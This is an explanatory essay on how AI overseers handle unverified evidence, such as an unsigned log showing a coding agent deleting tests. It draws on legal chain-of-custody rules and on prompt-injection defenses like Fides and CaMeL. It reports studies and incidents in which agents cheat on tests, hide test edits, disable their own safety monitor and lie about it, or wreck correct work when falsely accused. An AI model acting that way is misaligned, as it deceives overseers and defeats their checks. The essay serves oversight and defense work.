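# Handling Evidence That Can Be Neither Trusted nor Rejected Yet in AI Oversight

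## What it means to hold evidence in suspense

AI systems now do a lot of work that other AI systems check. The overseer is the person or model that does the checking. Overseers seldom watch the conduct they judge. They read web pages, tool results, logs, tips and the accused system's own account of what it did, and much of this comes with no indication of whether it is reliable. Holding such material in suspense means keeping it available for thought and investigation, without relying on it as fact or discarding it, until someone learns more. Material in that state is called a suspended item.

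Suppose an AI reviewer is checking the work of a coding agent, which has reported that its task is finished and the tests pass. The reviewer then receives a log excerpt in which the agent deletes the failing tests just before reporting success. The excerpt lacks a cryptographic signature, which would show which machine wrote it and reveal any later change, and nobody knows who sent it. The reviewer has to decide what to do with it.

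### Believing it, discarding it, asking the agent

If a reviewer accepts an unsigned excerpt as proof of wrongdoing, anyone who can send the reviewer text can frame any agent. Insiders can also falsify evidence. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating harm done by groups of AI agents, includes in its threat model a "colluding recorder" who controls part of the logging and can omit, reorder or fabricate entries. An honest colleague might also attach the log of a different run by mistake.

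False accusations can fairly easily lead AI agents to damage correct work. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 365 tasks in which an agent has finished its work correctly and is then falsely accused of a mistake. The facts that would refute the accusation are in an outside system the agent cannot reach, so the right response is to keep the work and ask for the missing evidence. Of the 14 models in the main test, the worst damaged correct work in 60% of runs and the best in 12.5%. One model, told that a website's security certificate setting was causing errors, removed the setting even though it had acknowledged that no replacement existed and that the removal would take the encrypted site offline. Two models were given a written rule that required new, checkable evidence before they reversed verified work, and the share of runs with damage fell from 42%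 to 13%. However, every accusation in this benchmark is false, so an agent that ignored all accusations would get a perfect score.

Some coding agents do cheat, so a reviewer that discards every log it cannot authenticate will sooner or later discard the only trace of real misconduct. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude models programming tasks whose visible tests no correct solution could pass, which makes every pass a cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180, and Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180. They nearly always cheated by writing code to fit the one bad test. But in three runs Sonnet altered the test file itself, ran the tests, and restored the original in its next step, so only the step-by-step log showed the change. Ghosh built the logging tool and so has some interest in logs proving useful, but the episode is hard to explain away. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025)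 also found that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code cheated openly in an environment where agents could edit the test files.

Asking an agent what it did can work well. In Ghosh's study, the agents admitted all 55 cheats in the main study when the experimenter requested a final report, although Sonnet and Opus had volunteered nothing in 52 out of 52 cases. But agents can also lie when they report on themselves. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes a case from October 2026, disclosed by OpenAI, in which an agent assigned to migrate a program removed the program's connection to a safety monitor and then falsely told the user that it had not. An agent's account of its own conduct is worth having, but it has to be held in suspense along with the log.

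### Four questions that run together

An overseer can ask whether any such item is authentic, whether it is true, whether it is relevant, and whether any instructions in it have authority. Overseers can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the others, and a lot of bad handling of evidence starts with that mistake.

Authentication means showing that an item is what someone says it is. For the excerpt, that means showing that the logging software on the agent's machine wrote these lines during this task and that nobody has changed them since. The evidence for this comes from the item's provenance (the record of where it came from and what has happened to it) and its chain of custody (the documented sequence of everyone who held it). A valid signature would establish most of this, but it would not show that the lines are correct, because a faulty logging program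 signs its errors too. Lines that a colleague retyped from memory would be inauthentic but might still be accurate.

Whether the agent deleted the tests therefore needs a separate check, for example against the repository's history or a backup. Even a confirmed deletion may be misleading without context. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) lists "the log that captured events but not context" among the gaps that attackers exploit. Ghosh found a harmless example in a pilot with a small model. The record of the model's actions was authentic and accurate, but a label based only on that record wrongly marked nine runs as false reports of success. In all nine, the model had edited a test that contradicted another test, which the instructions did not forbid, and had disclosed the edit in its report.

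Relevance depends on what the reviewer has to decide. If the issue is whether the agent deceived its user, the deletion matters only alongside what the agent reported afterwards. If the issue is whether the code works, the reviewer can run the original tests again and hardly needs the excerpt. A direct check like this is often the easiest way around a dispute about evidence, and overseers should look for one early.

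Now suppose the excerpt ends with a line telling its reader to revert the agent's changes and revoke its access. Even if the excerpt is authentic, true and relevant, that doesn't give the line any authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, ranks sources of instructions by authority and gives tool outputs and quoted text none unless a higher-ranked source delegates it. If the origin of an instruction is unclear, the model should ask before taking any action with serious consequences. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly treats instructions inside documents and tool results as information. The same passage allows Claude to trust the output of a well-established programming tool, which is consistent because a source can be reliable without having the authority to give instructions. The command is also a reason to suspect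 the excerpt, since ordinary logs don't contain requests to revoke anyone's access.

### "Probably false" and "not yet assessed"

Two ideas from probability help with the log. A prior is how likely something seemed before the item arrived. A reviewer of Sonnet's work who has no other information might start from Ghosh's 22%, and should then lower it considerably because ordinary tasks, unlike Ghosh's, can be passed honestly. A conditional probability is how likely one thing is if another is true. On 60 impossible tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times under the plain prompt and 8 times when one added sentence warned that an AI reviewer would read the transcript. The probability of cheating was therefore about 37% given no warning and 13% given the warning.

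The reviewer can reason about the excerpt in the same way, by asking how likely the agent is to have misled its user if the excerpt is genuine. The reviewer can answer that question before anyone knows whether the excerpt is genuine. A line of reasoning that assumes one answer to an open question is a branch, and an overseer can follow several branches without committing to any.

A probability does not show how much work went into it. Suppose the reviewer has compared the excerpt with the log on the agent's own machine and found the lines missing. The excerpt is now probably false, for a reason the reviewer can state. But a reviewer might put the chance that the excerpt is genuine at 20% even if nobody had made the comparison. Once the comparison is done, the reviewer can reasonably turn to other things. Until then, treating the 20% as a finding would be a blunder, because a five-minute check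 could move it a long way up or down.

The label "not yet assessed" is also easily lost. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, gave AI monitors a proposed action with a note saying it was authorized, and varied whether the note presented that claim as unverified. When it did not, approval of risky actions rose from 5% to 60% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% in Qwen2.5-14B, both small, old models. In the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, approval rose from 6% to about 98%. This can happen without an attack on the system. When Hu had models compress such notes for storage, the unverified status disappeared from 36% to 90% of the notes, depending on the model.

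Keeping the label also has a drawback, because it lowered Llama's approval of harmless requests from 70% to 40%. The model responded to "unverified" almost as if it meant "no", which is the confusion the label is supposed to prevent.

An overseer that can only accept or reject evidence cannot record it as unresolved, and the obvious fix is to add a third answer. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) uses an audit prompt that does this. The auditing model marks each requirement as satisfied, violated or unknown, and the prompt includes a warning that an agent's claims are not proof. The software changes any verdict that cites no valid evidence to unknown. With only the excerpt to go on, a claim that the agent left the tests intact would be marked unknown, which seems right.

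However, giving a model the option to defer doesn't make its approvals and rejections any better. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) gave this option to a model that checks agents' steps, for use when the available observations could support neither approval nor rejection. The model was poor at judging when to defer. Even on the cases it chose to decide, its score for telling good steps from bad fell from 0.62 with short windows of context to 0.18 with windows four times as long.

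### What security, law and debate each protect

The reviewer's problem is part of what AI researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of finding methods that let a weaker judge supervise work it could not fully check alone. A coding agent may take thousands of steps, and verifying each one could be as much work for the reviewer as doing the job itself. Three older or related practices are useful here, and they differ mainly in what they are meant to protect.

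Computer security protects actions, typically by quarantining a suspect item where people and programs can examine it but where it cannot trigger actions or mix with trusted data. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* explains that an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. Cutting the connection between them lets the reviewer read a poisoned log safely. Many systems also attach an integrity label, which shows whether data came from a trusted source and stays with everything derived from it. Neither quarantine nor labeling establishes what the reviewer should believe about the agent.

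In a jury trial, the judge protects the verdict by deciding which evidence jurors may hear, partly because they cannot simply forget what they have heard. Supporting proof often arrives late, so courts also use conditional admission, which lets evidence in on the condition that the proof follows. For example, a court might admit the excerpt today if an engineer who can identify it is available only tomorrow. The legal approach suits questions that need a definite answer by some date, and it places more weight than the security approach on whether an item should be considered at all.

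Debate, a form of scalable oversight, can save a judge time. AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge who knows less than they do. One might argue that the excerpt is genuine and the other that someone forged it. Each has a motive to find the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge may only have to examine one disputed timestamp instead of the whole history of the run. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose. The debaters' claims are also held in suspense until the judge has checked them.

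### The order of the work

Before anyone summarizes the excerpt, the reviewer saves an unaltered copy, records when and through what channel it arrived, and marks it "not yet assessed". Hu's results are why this step comes first, since a later reader may see only the summary. Next, the reviewer isolates the excerpt so that no line in it can start a tool or enter the store of established facts. Then it considers what it would expect to find elsewhere, for instance in the repository's history, if the excerpt were genuine and if it were forged.

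Meanwhile, the agent's code is waiting for approval, and the reviewer has to act. Acting provisionally means choosing actions that are tolerable whichever explanation turns out to be right, such as delaying the merge, copying the repository, and running the original tests. Revoking the agent's access based on the excerpt alone would not qualify. In an emergency, the reviewer may have to act before doing much reasoning, so the order of these steps is only a default.

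Settling the matter requires new evidence, perhaps the original signed log, or a debate over the point on which the branches disagree. Suspension then ends in either release, which accepts the item for full use, or withdrawal, which rejects it and removes its effects. If the excerpt was forged, for example, the reviewer has to lift the delay, correct every summary that mentions deleted tests, and judge the agent's work from scratch. Any influence the excerpt still has on the new judgment is leakage. Experimenters can measure it by comparing that judgment with one from a reviewer that never saw the excerpt.

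## Recording where an item came from and admitting it on condition

Police and courts have long had methods for preserving an item and documenting its history. They need them because a trial may start a year after a search, and by then one bag of white powder is hard to tell from another. A chain of custody lets the prosecution account for everyone who held the bag in between. The same steps work fairly well for a log excerpt, although the most important part of the unsigned excerpt's history is already missing when it arrives.

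### Six steps, and what a gap does

The first step is collection. An officer who seizes a laptop records where it was, when she took it, who was present and whether it was running. She also has to avoid changing the evidence by taking it. Starting a computer alters many of its files, so examiners copy the drive through a device that blocks writing and work on the copy. The next step is identification, in which the officer gives the item a number and a description that fits nothing else, such as a serial number rather than "silver laptop".

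The examiner then computes a hash of the file at collection so that later changes can be detected. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. No publicly known method can construct a second file that matches a given SHA-256 string. The examiner can therefore compute the hash again in court, and if the two strings match, the file has not changed since collection.

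Sealing is the physical counterpart of hashing. The officer puts the laptop in a tamper-evident bag and signs across the seal. A file goes into storage that accepts new material but doesn't let anyone overwrite the old. Examiners want this as well as the hash, because a hash can reveal that a file has changed but can't restore the original. A transfer log then records each handover, with the names of both people, the time and the reason. At the last step, presentation, a witness identifies the exhibit, goes through the log and confirms that the seal is intact or the hash still matches.

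A gap is a period that nobody can account for, such as a weekend when the bag was neither in the evidence room nor at the laboratory. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the US Supreme Court repeated the general rule that gaps normally affect the weight of evidence and not its admissibility. The jury hears about the missing weekend and decides how much it matters. Judges are stricter about interchangeable things like powder than about a pistol with a serial number, because the number goes a long way toward showing that it is the same pistol, which the chain of custody would otherwise have to show. If the gap is so serious that no reasonable juror could conclude that this is the same item, the judge excludes the item.

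An unsigned text log is a lot more like powder than like a pistol, since anyone can type one.

### What a hash taken on arrival proves

Suppose the excerpt reaches the reviewer at 14:02 as an attachment. The reviewer's software saves the raw file and computes its hash. It then records the hash, the time, the channel and the sender's claimed identity in a register that accepts new entries but that neither the reviewer nor the agent can rewrite. If the hash were instead kept in the same folder as the file, anyone who altered the file could replace the hash with one that matches.

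A week later, a second overseer opens the file, recomputes the hash and gets the same string. She now knows that the file is exactly what the software registered at 14:02, and that neither the agent under review nor a summarizing model has edited it since. If the agent's developer claims that the reviewer's own system inserted the damaging lines, she can answer in a few seconds.

But the hash gives no evidence about what happened to the excerpt before 14:02. If someone removed three lines at 13:50, or invented the whole excerpt, the hash would still match. Nor does it show who wrote the lines, whether others are missing or whether the agent really deleted any tests. A later reader might also see "hash verified" next to the excerpt and remember only "verified", so the register should contain the narrower statement "unchanged since arrival at 14:02".

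To trace an item further back, the reviewer needs a record that somebody else made earlier. The logging software on the agent's machine could hash each entry together with the previous hash as it writes the log, and send the results to a separate server. Nobody could then remove or reorder entries without causing a mismatch with the server's hashes from that point on. The reviewer would need the hashes of individual entries or the complete log, because an excerpt doesn't have the same hash as the file it came from. This arrangement can't stop a colluding recorder from writing false entries.

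Even a genuine excerpt can fail to match the original, because copying text out of a chat window can change its line endings or drop invisible characters. The software should therefore save the file as it arrived, not the text as it looks on a screen.

### Two standards of proof

The chain of custody is one way to authenticate an exhibit. In US federal courts, the Federal Rules of Evidence set how much authentication is needed. Under Rule 901(a), the proponent (the side offering the item) must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item "is what the proponent claims it is". This evidence can come from a witness who knows the item or from distinctive details in the item itself. If an excerpt contains the correct internal names of the tests, that is some evidence that it is genuine, though an insider could have copied the names into a fake.

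"Enough to support a finding" is a low standard, and some questions require a higher one. Rule 104(a) makes the judge responsible for preliminary questions, such as whether a witness is qualified or whether evidence is admissible. As Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the text of Rule 104(a) doesn't give a standard of proof, so the Supreme Court supplied one in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987). The proponent must prove the preliminary fact by a preponderance of the evidence, which means the judge must find it more likely than not. *Bourjaily* concerned an alleged conspirator's statements, which were admissible only if there was a conspiracy. The Court let the judge consider the statements themselves when deciding whether there was one. A judge deciding preliminary questions can consider almost anything, because only the evidence rules on privilege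 bind her at that stage.

*Huddleston v. United States* (1988) set out the lower standard. Huddleston was on trial over stolen videotapes, and the prosecution wanted to show that he had earlier sold stolen televisions, which would suggest that he knew the tapes were stolen. The proof that the televisions were stolen was thin. He had offered a lot of them at a very low price and had no bill of sale. The Court held that the judge should look at all the evidence and ask whether a jury could reasonably find it more likely than not that the televisions were stolen. The judge should not weigh credibility or decide whether they were stolen.

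The two standards can lead to opposite rulings on the same log. Suppose an engineer testifies that she recognizes the excerpt as the output of the company's logging software, but the judge finds her unconvincing and puts the chance that it is genuine at 30%. The excerpt goes to the jury under the *Huddleston* standard, since reasonable jurors could believe the engineer, but it is excluded under the *Bourjaily* standard. Authentication normally falls under the lower *Huddleston* standard. The drafting committee justifies this by saying that the jury is as well placed as the judge to decide such questions and is unlikely to be misled, but there is now some evidence against that claim.

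### Letting it in now and proving it later

Rule 104(b) provides for conditional admission of evidence whose relevance depends on another fact. *Rule 104. Preliminary Questions* reproduces the current text, under which the proponent must offer proof "sufficient to support a finding that the fact does exist", and the court may admit the evidence "on the condition that the proof be introduced later". Berman (2026), in *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead*, quotes the drafters' examples from 1972. A letter that appears to come from Y has no value as an admission by Y unless Y wrote or authorized it, and a spoken warning doesn't show that X had notice unless X heard it.

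A lawyer offers the letter in the morning and promises to present evidence later that Y wrote it, perhaps through a handwriting witness who can only attend in the afternoon. The judge admits the letter subject to that evidence, and the jury reads it. If the witness then persuades the judge that a reasonable jury could attribute the letter to Y, it stays in evidence, though the jurors can still decide that Y didn't write it.

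Rule 104(b) doesn't specify what happens if the witness never testifies, but under *Huddleston* the judge must instruct the jury to disregard the evidence if the proof falls short. The judge doesn't have to keep track of whether the promised proof arrives. The opponent has to notice that it hasn't and move to strike the letter, and if the opponent forgets, the letter may well stay in evidence. If the letter has done more harm than an instruction could repair, the judge can declare a mistrial.

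### Is conditional relevance a myth?

Some evidence scholars think the idea behind Rule 104(b) is confused. The law professor Vaughn Ball argued this in *The Myth of Conditional Relevancy* (1980). Evidence is relevant under Rule 401 if it makes a fact that matters even slightly more or less probable. A shouted warning makes it more probable that X knew of the danger even if nobody can prove that X heard it, because X may have heard it. The warning is irrelevant only if X certainly didn't hear it. So on Ball's view, doubt about the connecting fact reduces the value of the evidence but doesn't make it irrelevant, and a special rule for "conditional" relevance is unnecessary.

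Ronald Allen, a law professor at Northwestern, reached a similar conclusion by a different route in 1992. He argued that all relevance is conditional because all evidence needs some further premise to connect it to the case. In May 2026, he gave the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules the example of a prison fight in which the question was who attacked first. The prisoner wanted to show that the guards were putting on leather gloves as they came to his cell. The prison was the town's main employer, and everyone there knew that gloves meant the guards intended to fight. A jury in New York or Chicago would need a witness to explain this. The evidence depends on the same connecting fact in both places, and the only difference is whether the jurors already know it.

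I think the critics are right about the theory, but the practice they criticize is still useful. One committee member told Allen's audience that she had never seen Rule 104(b) cause trouble, because people understand that A matters only if B can be proven.

 

An overseer can adopt the useful habit of writing down which premises are in doubt without adopting the theory. The excerpt is evidence about the agent's honesty only if it comes from this run and the files it mentions were the failing tests. The overseer doesn't need to list premises that aren't in doubt, such as that the computer's clock runs forwards.

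The dispute also affects what authentication means, which Eric Johnson, a law professor at Illinois, addresses in *What Authentication Requires* (2025). The paper begins with the murder trial of Deonte Walker. Police had found nine-millimeter shell casings at the scene but no gun. On Walker's phone they found four photographs of handguns, including one of him holding what looked like a nine-millimeter weapon. His lawyer objected that nobody had shown that the guns were real, let alone that one of them was the murder weapon. The trial judge admitted the photographs, and the appeals court agreed, because the prosecution had claimed only that they were "gun photos found on defendant's phone" and had authenticated them as such.

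According to Johnson, most courts would require more, because they read Rule 901 as requiring proof of every fact on which the exhibit's relevance depends. Someone who offers a screenshot of a message must therefore usually show who wrote it. In one Connecticut case, proof that messages came from a woman's Facebook account did not show that she had sent them. Johnson calls this the prescriptive reading, and it relies on the idea that Ball and Allen attack. He prefers a descriptive reading, under which proponents have to support only the claims they make about the item. To answer the worry that this requires too little, he treats reliability as a separate condition of admissibility.

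On the descriptive reading, the reviewer can authenticate the excerpt almost at once as "a text file that an unknown sender delivered at 14:02", because the hash and the register prove that. The stronger claim, that the file is "the agent's log from this run", is still unproven, but a careless system could easily pass the file on under that description. Whichever reading is right for courts, the register should state exactly which claim the evidence supports.

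The rulemakers have largely sided with Allen on relevance. Furman, a federal judge who chairs the advisory committee, reports that its members voted without opposition in May 2026 to seek public comment on a revised Rule 104. The revision would add the *Bourjaily* standard to Rule 104(a) and remove the sentence in Rule 104(b) about relevance that depends on a fact. Instead, the proponent of any evidence would have to show that a jury could reasonably find it relevant under Rule 401, and the judge could rely on common knowledge as well as formal proof. According to U.S. Courts, the comment period runs from August 14, 2026 to February 15, 2027.

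Berman regrets the end of conditional relevance, but the proposed text still lets a court admit evidence on the condition that "further proof" follows. According to the committee's note, judges have the same discretion under Rule 104(a).

### Fakes, and false claims of fakery

The low bar for authentication assumes that jurors can tell a genuine exhibit from a fake, or at least know when they can't. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) describes a test of this assumption. The researchers asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to sort 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages into authentic and AI-generated. Participants did slightly worse than chance overall, scoring at chance on images and audio and below it on video and text. Legal training didn't help, and people were most confident about the type of material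 they judged least accurately.

Participants accepted too many synthetic images and audio clips as real and dismissed too much genuine video and text as fake. Scores just below chance may depend on which 28 items the researchers picked, so the claim that people do worse than chance is less secure than the claim that they are bad at telling real media from synthetic. The participants were also people looking at ordinary media, not AI models reading logs. Still, the result for text is discouraging for any reviewer who hopes to tell whether an excerpt is genuine by reading it closely.

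Wrongly dismissing real evidence is part of a problem that lawyers call the liar's dividend. Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, a person incriminated by a genuine recording can call it fake and hope to be believed. In a Thomson Reuters article on AI evidence, the legal scholar Maura Grossman warns that too much talk of fakes could make jurors cynical about all evidence, "even legitimate evidence".

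Judges have handled such claims unevenly. The Berkeley Technology Law Journal describes a trial in which the judge let the defense ask a government agent whether a video might be AI-manipulated, even though the defense lawyer, when asked, could offer no support for the theory. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), by contrast, an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because the defense had not connected it to the messages in the case. Under new Canadian guidance, judges should look at the rest of the evidence, neither accepting a claim of fakery just because the technology exists nor dismissing it without consideration (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*). In one Ontario case that the guidance cites, the court accepted that deepfakes are improving but still rejected an unsupported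 claim that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

### Draft Rules 901(c) and 707

Draft Rule 901(c) is the advisory committee's attempt to deal with both fakes and false claims of fakery. An opponent who claims that generative AI fabricated an exhibit must first support the claim with enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If the opponent does so, the proponent must then persuade the judge that the exhibit is more likely than not authentic. Under the present Rule 901, a witness who recognizes the people in a video would normally be enough to authenticate it. That would not be enough at this second stage, because the witness could be sincere and still be looking at a fake. If the judge admits the video, the opponent can still argue to the jury that it is fake.

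Suppose the unsigned excerpt came up in court under this draft, and the agent's developer produced a server record showing that the agent's machine was off at the time printed on the excerpt. That would probably be enough to shift the burden to the other side, which could no longer rely on an engineer who finds the format familiar and would need something like the signed original.

The hard part is the opponent's first showing. In the minutes attached to Furman's report, Elizabeth Shapiro of the Department of Justice objected by asking how anyone could ever make that showing if these fakes are undetectable. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, pointed to other signs, such as which device the file came from and whether it sits among other genuine files. Furman worried instead that a defendant might shift the burden too easily by swearing that he isn't the person in the video. Wang, Cerrone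 and Sevier would shift the burden once the opponent gives a "specific, articulable basis" for suspicion, which sounds easier to meet than the committee's test.

Several members doubted that courts need the rule at all. Only 15 of the 931 federal trial judges who responded to a survey had faced a deepfake challenge, and Starling Lab (2026) points out that courts were already dealing with fake double-exposed photographs in the 1860s. But the survey doesn't capture fakes that nobody challenged. One judge's response mentioned a defendant who had fabricated audiovisual evidence that got another person indicted. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, traces what appears to be the same case to Texas, where a confidential informant had supplied the material. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. Nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination caught the fabrication,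 and nobody has established that the informant used AI.

Draft Rule 707 covers a different problem, which is whether evidence that everyone agrees came from a machine is reliable. It would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert witness and the same opinion from a human would count as expert testimony. That party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. This would ordinarily take an expert, though in exceptional cases strong validation studies might be enough. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that a tool that copies the contents of a phone may need no expert, but the output of an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and infers who knows whom is an opinion. By the same reasoning, the raw excerpt and a model's summary of it are different kinds of evidence, and a perfect chain of custody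 for the excerpt does not show that the summary is reliable.

Neither draft is close to becoming law. The committee published an earlier version of Rule 707 in August 2025 and received 59 written comments, of which 3 supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. In May 2026 the committee postponed decisions on both drafts until it heard from technologists and litigators at its meeting in Boston on October 15. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the earliest Rule 707 could take effect was then more than three years away.

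Little has been published about the Boston meeting so far, partly because the committee normally releases its minutes with the papers for its next meeting. The day after the meeting, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta about deepfakes in court. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules, amid worries about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. For now, an exhibit that someone calls a deepfake is still subject to the ordinary, low standard for authentication in Rule 901(a).

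### What an overseer can borrow

Recording each item on arrival is the easiest practice to carry over to AI oversight. It takes almost no computation, so software can do it for every item. It should, because nobody knows when a file arrives whether it will matter a week later.

The separation between gatekeeper and judge is also worth copying. A developer could have one model run the checks on the excerpt, as a trial judge would, and a second model decide whether the agent deceived its user. The second model would see the excerpt only after the first released it. Given how the lawyers did in the detection study, the gatekeeper shouldn't rely on being better at spotting forgeries by inspection. Its advantage has to come from access to the repository, the backups and the agent's machine. If both models are copies of the same system, a forgery that fools one will probably fool the other, which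 is another reason to prefer outside checks to a second reading.

A shifting burden of proof would save a lot of work, since a reviewer can't closely examine each of several thousand log lines. Items from a known, signed source could pass on a light check until someone gives a specific reason to doubt them. After that, an item would have to be more likely than not genuine before it counted against the agent. An accused agent's remark that logs can be forged would not be a specific reason, but its claim that the machine was off at the time would be, because the reviewer can check it. In a company where the logging software signs everything, the missing signature is a good reason for doubt on its own, though it would mean little in court, where most exhibits have none. The excerpt should therefore start under the heavier burden in such a company.

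Courts also rely on opposing lawyers to do much of the testing of evidence, which includes moving to strike it when promised proof fails to appear. Nobody has that job in an AI review pipeline unless a designer assigns it. Each conditional admission therefore needs a named checker and an expiry date, and the item should be withdrawn by default if the proof hasn't arrived by then. Some committee members were also reassured that offering fabricated evidence in court is a crime. The anonymous sender of a log excerpt probably risks nothing, so forgeries may be much more common in AI oversight than you would expect from the judges' survey.

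A court also has to reach a verdict on the proof available by the end of the trial, and reopening it later is difficult. A reviewer can wait for the signed log and change its mind when the log arrives, which is mostly an advantage. But the excerpt could stay unresolved for months and influence every later review of the same agent. The easiest deadline to use is the decision that the item bears on. If the excerpt's origin is still unknown when the reviewer has to approve or reject the agent's code, the reviewer can decide using the other evidence and note in the register what proof would reopen the question.

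## Isolating an item so that it can be read but not obeyed

Once the reviewer's software has saved and registered the log excerpt, somebody has to read it, and a hostile file can do harm when someone reads it. Computer security has long handled this problem with quarantine. When antivirus software flags a file, it moves the file to a protected folder, usually scrambles the contents so that nobody can run them by accident, and records where the file came from. An analyst can study a copy on an isolated machine, and an administrator can later restore or delete the file. Mail systems similarly hold suspicious messages outside the inbox and let an administrator read the text without loading images or opening attachments.

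This works because an analyst can read every byte of a virus without running it. A language model has no equivalent separation between reading and running. It receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the log excerpt as one stream of text, and anything in the stream can affect what it writes next. The model has to read the line about revoking the agent's access to find out what the excerpt contains, and it may then comply. Security researchers call text planted to cause this a prompt injection.

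Developers train models to ignore embedded instructions, but nobody can guarantee that they will. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system, consistently got past the defenses of GPT-5.5. In two designs from 2025, Microsoft's Fides and Google DeepMind's CaMeL, the software around the model is arranged so that little damage results if the model obeys the excerpt it reads.

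### Labels that travel with the data

Both designs use information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s for tracking what has influenced a piece of data. Microsoft's developer article *Information-flow control* divides the technique into three steps.

First, software attaches an integrity label to every input. In the simplest scheme, the label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", so the user's request is labeled trusted and the unsigned excerpt untrusted. Many systems add a confidentiality label that lists who may read the data.

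Next, the software labels whatever the agent produces. Anything derived from several inputs gets the least trusted label among them, so a summary of nine signed logs and one unsigned excerpt is untrusted. Researchers write this as T ⊔ U = U, where T means trusted, U means untrusted, and ⊔ combines two labels. Confidentiality labels combine by a similar rule. In Microsoft's example, an assistant reads one email that Alex and Priya may see and another that Alex and Marco may see. Only Alex may see a reply based on both, so the assistant can't send that reply to Marco on its own.

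In the last step, a program with no language model in it checks each tool call before it runs by comparing the labels with the policy for that tool. The policy for revoking an agent's access might require that nothing untrusted influenced the decision, while the policy for opening another log might require nothing. Because the program uses only the labels, persuasive wording in the excerpt has no effect on it.

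Suppose the reviewer's model reads the excerpt. Its whole conversation is untrusted from then on, so the program will refuse to revoke anyone's access, as the designer intended. But the program will also refuse to let the reviewer merge good code.

### Fides

Fides reduces this problem by keeping untrusted text from the main model. It follows a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which the main model plans and can use tools, while an isolated second model without tools reads the untrusted text.

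When the planner fetches a file, the software compares the file's label with the label of the conversation so far. If the file is less trusted, the software stores its contents in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. It can do this field by field, so that a trusted date stays visible next to a hidden message body. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents. If a user asks it to send three emails to a colleague, the planner can choose the tool and the recipient from the request alone and attach the hidden text.

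When a task depends on what the text contains, the planner can open the variable, but this makes its own conversation untrusted. It can instead send the variable to the isolated reader with a question and a fixed answer format, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. The software blocks any output outside that format, so the reader can't pass on a sentence from the file. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label records that the answer is untrusted and how much information its format can carry. A policy can then be more lenient with an untrusted yes or no than with an untrusted paragraph.

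Microsoft's researchers tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, travel, banking and Slack software. It has 97 user tasks and 36 goals that an attacker tries to plant. 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent running GPT-4o. Hiding text in variables cut this to 21, and adding the label checks cut it to zero. The table shows the share of user tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

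| Environment (number of tasks) | No defense | Labels and checks, no hiding | Fides with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office (40) | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel (20) | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking (16) | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (21) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding text restored a good part of the performance lost to the checks, except in travel. There, the policies already allow most tools to run on untrusted data, and GPT-4o often used variables incorrectly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, Fides's travel score rose to 68%. Some of the remaining failures were by design, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

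The researchers left the fixed answer formats out of this test because most AgentDojo tasks don't need them. We can therefore learn little from the results about the part of Fides that an overseer would probably use most.

Prudentia, a successor to Fides, gives the planner the labels and policies and requires it to justify opening a variable before doing so. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, tested it with o3-mini on AgentDojo. It completed 59.1% of tasks without asking a person for anything, compared with 50.1% for Fides and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needs permission for every consequential action. On 84 test cases from WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, attacks diverted an undefended agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the website, but never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia also completed at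 least as many tasks as the undefended agent in every setting, because the planted text did not distract it.

WASP is a fairly easy test for this kind of defense, though, because the agent can do its only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, without reading anything a stranger wrote. A reviewer can't judge a log without reading the untrusted text in it.

### CaMeL

In CaMeL, the planner writes the whole plan before the system reads any untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the process. The planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs the program and makes all the tool calls. When the program needs information from an untrusted document, it calls the isolated reader as a function, and the reader returns structured data such as a date or an address.

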